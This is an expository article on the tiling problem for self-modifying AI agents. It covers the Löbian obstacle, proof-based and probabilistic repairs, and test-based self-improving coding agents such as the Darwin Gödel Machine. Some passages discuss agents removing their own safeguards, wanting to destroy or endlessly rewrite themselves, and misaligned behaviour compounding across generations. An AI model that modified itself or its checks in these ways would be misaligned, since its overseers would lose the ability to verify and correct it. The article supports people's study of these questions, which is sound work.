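The Löbian obstacle still applies to the successor's theory, so each successor has to use a weaker theory than the agent that approved it. An agent that starts from T₇ can rewrite itself seven times but can't justify an eighth rewrite in the same way, however good the next suggester is.

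A designer could start with T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ instead. At one rewrite a day, the levels would last for more than 2,700 years, but a program that rewrote itself a thousand times a second would use them up in 17 minutes. Ordinary actions may also use up levels, because an agent that justifies an action by what it will do afterwards has to trust the program that makes the next decision, even if that program is the same one.

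### Two ways to avoid running out

The 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describes two repairs that remove the limit. The first, due to Herreshoff, is an infinite series of theories, each of which proves the soundness of the next, so an agent can always move on to another theory. According to *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a forum post from a MIRI workshop, an agent using this repair falls into the procrastination paradox.

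Fallenstein and Soares report a safer version, found by Fallenstein, in which all the theories are true. In each theory, one can prove that the next theory's theorems are true, but only for theorems of the form "for every number ℓ, such-and-such holds", where a computer can check each case. An example is "for every ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world in the first ℓ steps". "The button eventually gets pressed" has a different form, because it is a claim that something happens at some step. An agent therefore can't use its successor's proof of it as a reason to wait.

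Comparisons of expected utility can take the permitted form if later rewards count for less. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the first counts for 1/2, the second for 1/4, the third for 1/8 and so on. Then an action is at least as good as the fallback if the following holds for every pair of numbers m and n:

action's total over the first m steps + the most it could still earn afterwards ≥ fallback's total over the first n steps

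Checking each pair takes only a finite calculation, at least when the environment is computable. If pressing the button earns the full reward at every step from then on, an agent that presses at once earns 3/4 in the first two steps. An agent that never presses has earned nothing after one step and can earn at most 1/2 after that. The calculation for m = 1 and n = 2 therefore refutes the claim that never pressing is just as good.

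This allows an unlimited series of rewrites, but the agent has to change its theory each time. An agent that uses the theory T₅ can trust a successor that uses T₆ but not one that uses T₅, including its own future self. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* describes how this kind of distrust makes most logical agents with a strict safety requirement want to destroy themselves, because they can't prove that they will be safe in future. An agent with an infinite series of theories can avoid this by rewriting itself slightly, but it then wants to rewrite itself whenever it examines its own code.

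The other repair in the 2013 paper lets the agent keep a single theory and adds an unspecified number, K, to it. Roughly, if K is above zero and the theory proves some statement about K, the agent may conclude that the statement holds with K − 1 in place of K. The agent never finds out what K is, so its proofs have to work for every value.

Suppose the parent wants to prove that all will be well for the next K steps. It builds a successor that takes over one step later and acts only on proofs that all will be well for K steps from then. When the successor finds such a proof, the parent can count on only K − 1 of those steps. Since one step has already passed, this is enough to cover the K steps the parent needed. The successor can rely on its own successor in the same way, using the same theory, so the chain can continue indefinitely.

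### Doubting one's own clone

The second repair has the strange consequence that the agent trusts an exact copy of itself about future decisions but not about the decision it faces now. If a copy proves now that an action is safe for K steps, the agent can conclude only that the action is safe for K − 1 steps. No time has passed to make up the difference, so the guarantee is one step too short.

*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* illustrates this with an imitation problem. An agent has to make a decision that requires a lot of computation, and sees that its clone, in the same situation, has already worked out what to do. The agent can prove that the clone takes only provably safe actions, and imitating it would save time. But the agent can't justify doing so, and has to repeat the whole calculation. The copier in the chocolate problem would trust the clone, but it trusts nothing except clones.

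Distrust may sometimes be the right response. A commenter on the post imagines a reliable predictor who tells the agent that it is about to take a certain action. If the agent trusted itself completely, it could reason that the action must be safe and then take it, whatever the action was, without anyone ever having checked it. In response, the post's author added the condition that the clone must have reached its decision by its own reasoning and not by imitating somebody else.

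The agent's past self poses a similar problem. Suppose an agent runs short of memory and writes a difficult theorem in a notebook. When it reads the entry a week later, it can infer that it once proved the theorem, but not that the theorem is true. Nik Weaver suggested letting an agent act on "it is provable that the theorem holds" just as it would act on the theorem itself, and likewise on "it is provable that it is provable", and so on. This lets the agent use the notebook, but it doesn't help with the clone, because the agent can't tell by watching the clone how many layers of "it is provable that" it would have to ignore.

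At the workshop, Yudkowsky objected that an agent using K trusts its later selves only because they are later. It still relies on a small change between parent and successor, which comes from the passing of time. The agent can keep its code unchanged, which is an advantage over the infinite series. But the repair works only for goals that the agent can state so that losing one step from K does no harm.

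### Agents that weigh probabilities

Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't automatically remove these problems. Fallenstein and Soares mention that a probabilistic system by Christiano and colleagues gets around the Löbian obstacle but falls into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. Another approach uses reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that let an agent look ahead to the result of any computation, including its own. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski notes that it is easy to trust someone whose every action you can foresee, but that such foresight is unrealistic.

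Demski and colleagues try to do without such foresight. They count one agent as trusting another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other when it has the chance, relative to a given set of possible modifications. Their main theorem is about UDT1.0, the version of updateless decision theory that chooses its response to one observation at a time. It requires five assumptions:

- **Limited self-modification.** A modification fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and that response can't be a further modification.
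- **Fairness.** Making a modification is worth exactly as much as pretending to make it and then responding that way anyway.
- **Faith in its own choices.** The agent expects at least as much from "whichever response I find best" as from the response that really is best.
- **Coordination.** The best response to one observation is the same whether the agent considers it alone or together with its response to another.
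- **Knowledge of its own procedure.** The agent knows that it will choose the response with the highest expected utility, though not which response that is.

Under these assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers a modification. For example, suppose that in the morning an agent can install a fixed response to a particular evening water level. Opening the gates would be worth 7 and keeping them shut 9, but the agent hasn't worked this out yet.

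1. By fairness, installing "open the gates" is worth the same as pretending to install it and then opening them, which is 7.
2. That can't be more than the best combination of a morning action and an evening response, which is 9.
3. By faith in its own choices, the agent expects at least 9 if it leaves the evening to the response that belongs to the best combination, whatever that turns out to be.
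4. By coordination, this is also the response it would choose if it considered the evening alone. It knows that it will choose this way, so it can expect 9 without installing anything.

The coordination assumption excludes cases in which UDT1.0 has a reason to change. In one example, an agent chooses twice between pressing a red button and a green one, and the experimenter erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it is 90% sure that it presses red on the other occasion, red has an expected payoff of $4.50 and green only $1. It may therefore choose red both times, and would do better to turn itself into an agent that plans both choices together.

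Demski and colleagues regard the faith assumption as a serious weakness. It is like assuming you know how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The theorem is consistent with the Vingean principle because the agent doesn't have to predict its later action, but the agent still has to estimate that action's value as well as if it could predict it.

The theorem also shows only that the agent has no reason to change, not that it would approve a better successor. The same is true of an agent that never changes. The assumptions leave almost no room for improvement, because a modification can only commit the agent to a response it could have chosen anyway. It can't give the agent a better way of choosing. Under the fairness assumption, two agents that behave alike also get the same outcome, however differently they think. These assumptions are reasonable for studying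 whether an agent would remove its own safeguards, which is the main concern of Demski and colleagues. But the theorem explains self-improvement no better than the copy rule does.

### An agent that can be wrong about its later choices

A follow-up note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the faith assumption by letting the agent underestimate the value of its later choice by some amount ε. If the other assumptions hold exactly, a modification can look better to the agent by at most ε. For instance, if the agent values its evening choice at 8.8 instead of 9, a modification can look better by at most 0.2.

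The note then considers an agent that faces the same decisions over many rounds and learns from the results. The agent may also be wrong about which response is best, as well as about how good that response is. Under further conditions, the agent's preference for any given modification, averaged over all rounds, goes to zero.

An agent's average error can go to zero even if it keeps making errors forever. Suppose the agent wrongly prefers a modification by a full point in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and has no such preference in other rounds. It has made this error 11 times by round 1,024, an average of about 0.01 points per round, and 21 times by round 1,048,576, an average of about 0.00002. That would be an excellent record for most purposes, but if the agent can make permanent changes to itself, a single error may do lasting harm.

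One further condition is that the probability of each response in one situation doesn't depend on the response in another. The note offers two ways to drop it. The agent can accept a policy that may not be the best overall, or it can commit to keep trying every combination of responses, though less and less often. Such experiments would normally be dangerous if some options were irreversible changes to the agent. Here the agent can pretend to make the change and act as if it had, which has the same value under the fairness assumption.

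*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* doesn't show that the agent approves better successors either. With enough exploration, the agent does about as well on average as any of its possible modifications would, so it gains nothing by changing. Modifications are still limited to a single response, and the agent evaluates them with the same belief system before and after. The note leaves open what happens if a successor has its own belief system, as any successor with a new way of reasoning would.

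### Testing the successor instead

Researchers who build self-improving programs mostly rely on tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, as a practical relative of Schmidhuber's design. It starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a fixed language model to solve programming tasks. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, and that agent studies its own test results and rewrites part of its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks it faced on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored lower than their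 parents, so a rule of accepting only improvements would have excluded them. Each agent differs from its parent and faces at most 200 SWE-bench tasks, so the method is neither copying nor exhaustive checking. It also offers no guarantee, and Zhang and colleagues warn that misaligned behaviour could grow from one generation to the next if the benchmark leaves out safety.

Newer systems of this kind score much higher. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents also learn from comparisons across several tasks and with agents from other lines of descent. The system raised a small open model's Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3% by rewriting only the program around the model. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists 78.3% for the same system on 60 tasks from SWE-bench, and 56.7% for an intermediate system. The models and task selections differ, so the figures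 don't show how much of the gain comes from better self-modification.

A higher test score is weak evidence that a rewrite is an improvement. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, tested a gate that accepts any update with a higher score on a validation set. On average, 45.59% of the updates it accepted were inferior. Some had scored higher by chance, and reusing the same test questions favours updates that happen to suit those questions. Their own gate requires more evidence to accept an update, and it reduced that share to 2.78%.

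Gao and colleagues prove that the expected share of unacceptable updates among those accepted stays below a chosen level, under assumptions that include a limit on how much reusing questions can inflate the scores. A level of 5% still allows an average of five unacceptable updates in every hundred accepted. An update is unacceptable only if it lowers performance by at least a set amount, so an exact copy counts as acceptable. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the proof that a Gödel machine needs with a statistical certificate, and acknowledge that this guarantee is weaker.

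These systems escape the Löbian obstacle partly because the component that evaluates successors stays the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change how it selects parents or maintains its archive. *Hyperagents* (2026) goes further and lets agents edit the procedure that produces new agents, but it keeps the archive and still tests variants. Gao and colleagues use a gate that checks changes to an agent's instructions, memory and tools, and it never has to approve another gate.

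A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* suggests that this may be good enough, because an AI could become very powerful even if the top level of its learning process never changed, and its designers could then avoid the hardest part of the tiling problem. Someone, apparently Demski, replies that without understanding the algorithm a system has learned, nobody can rule out that it contains agents with their own opinions about self-improvement.
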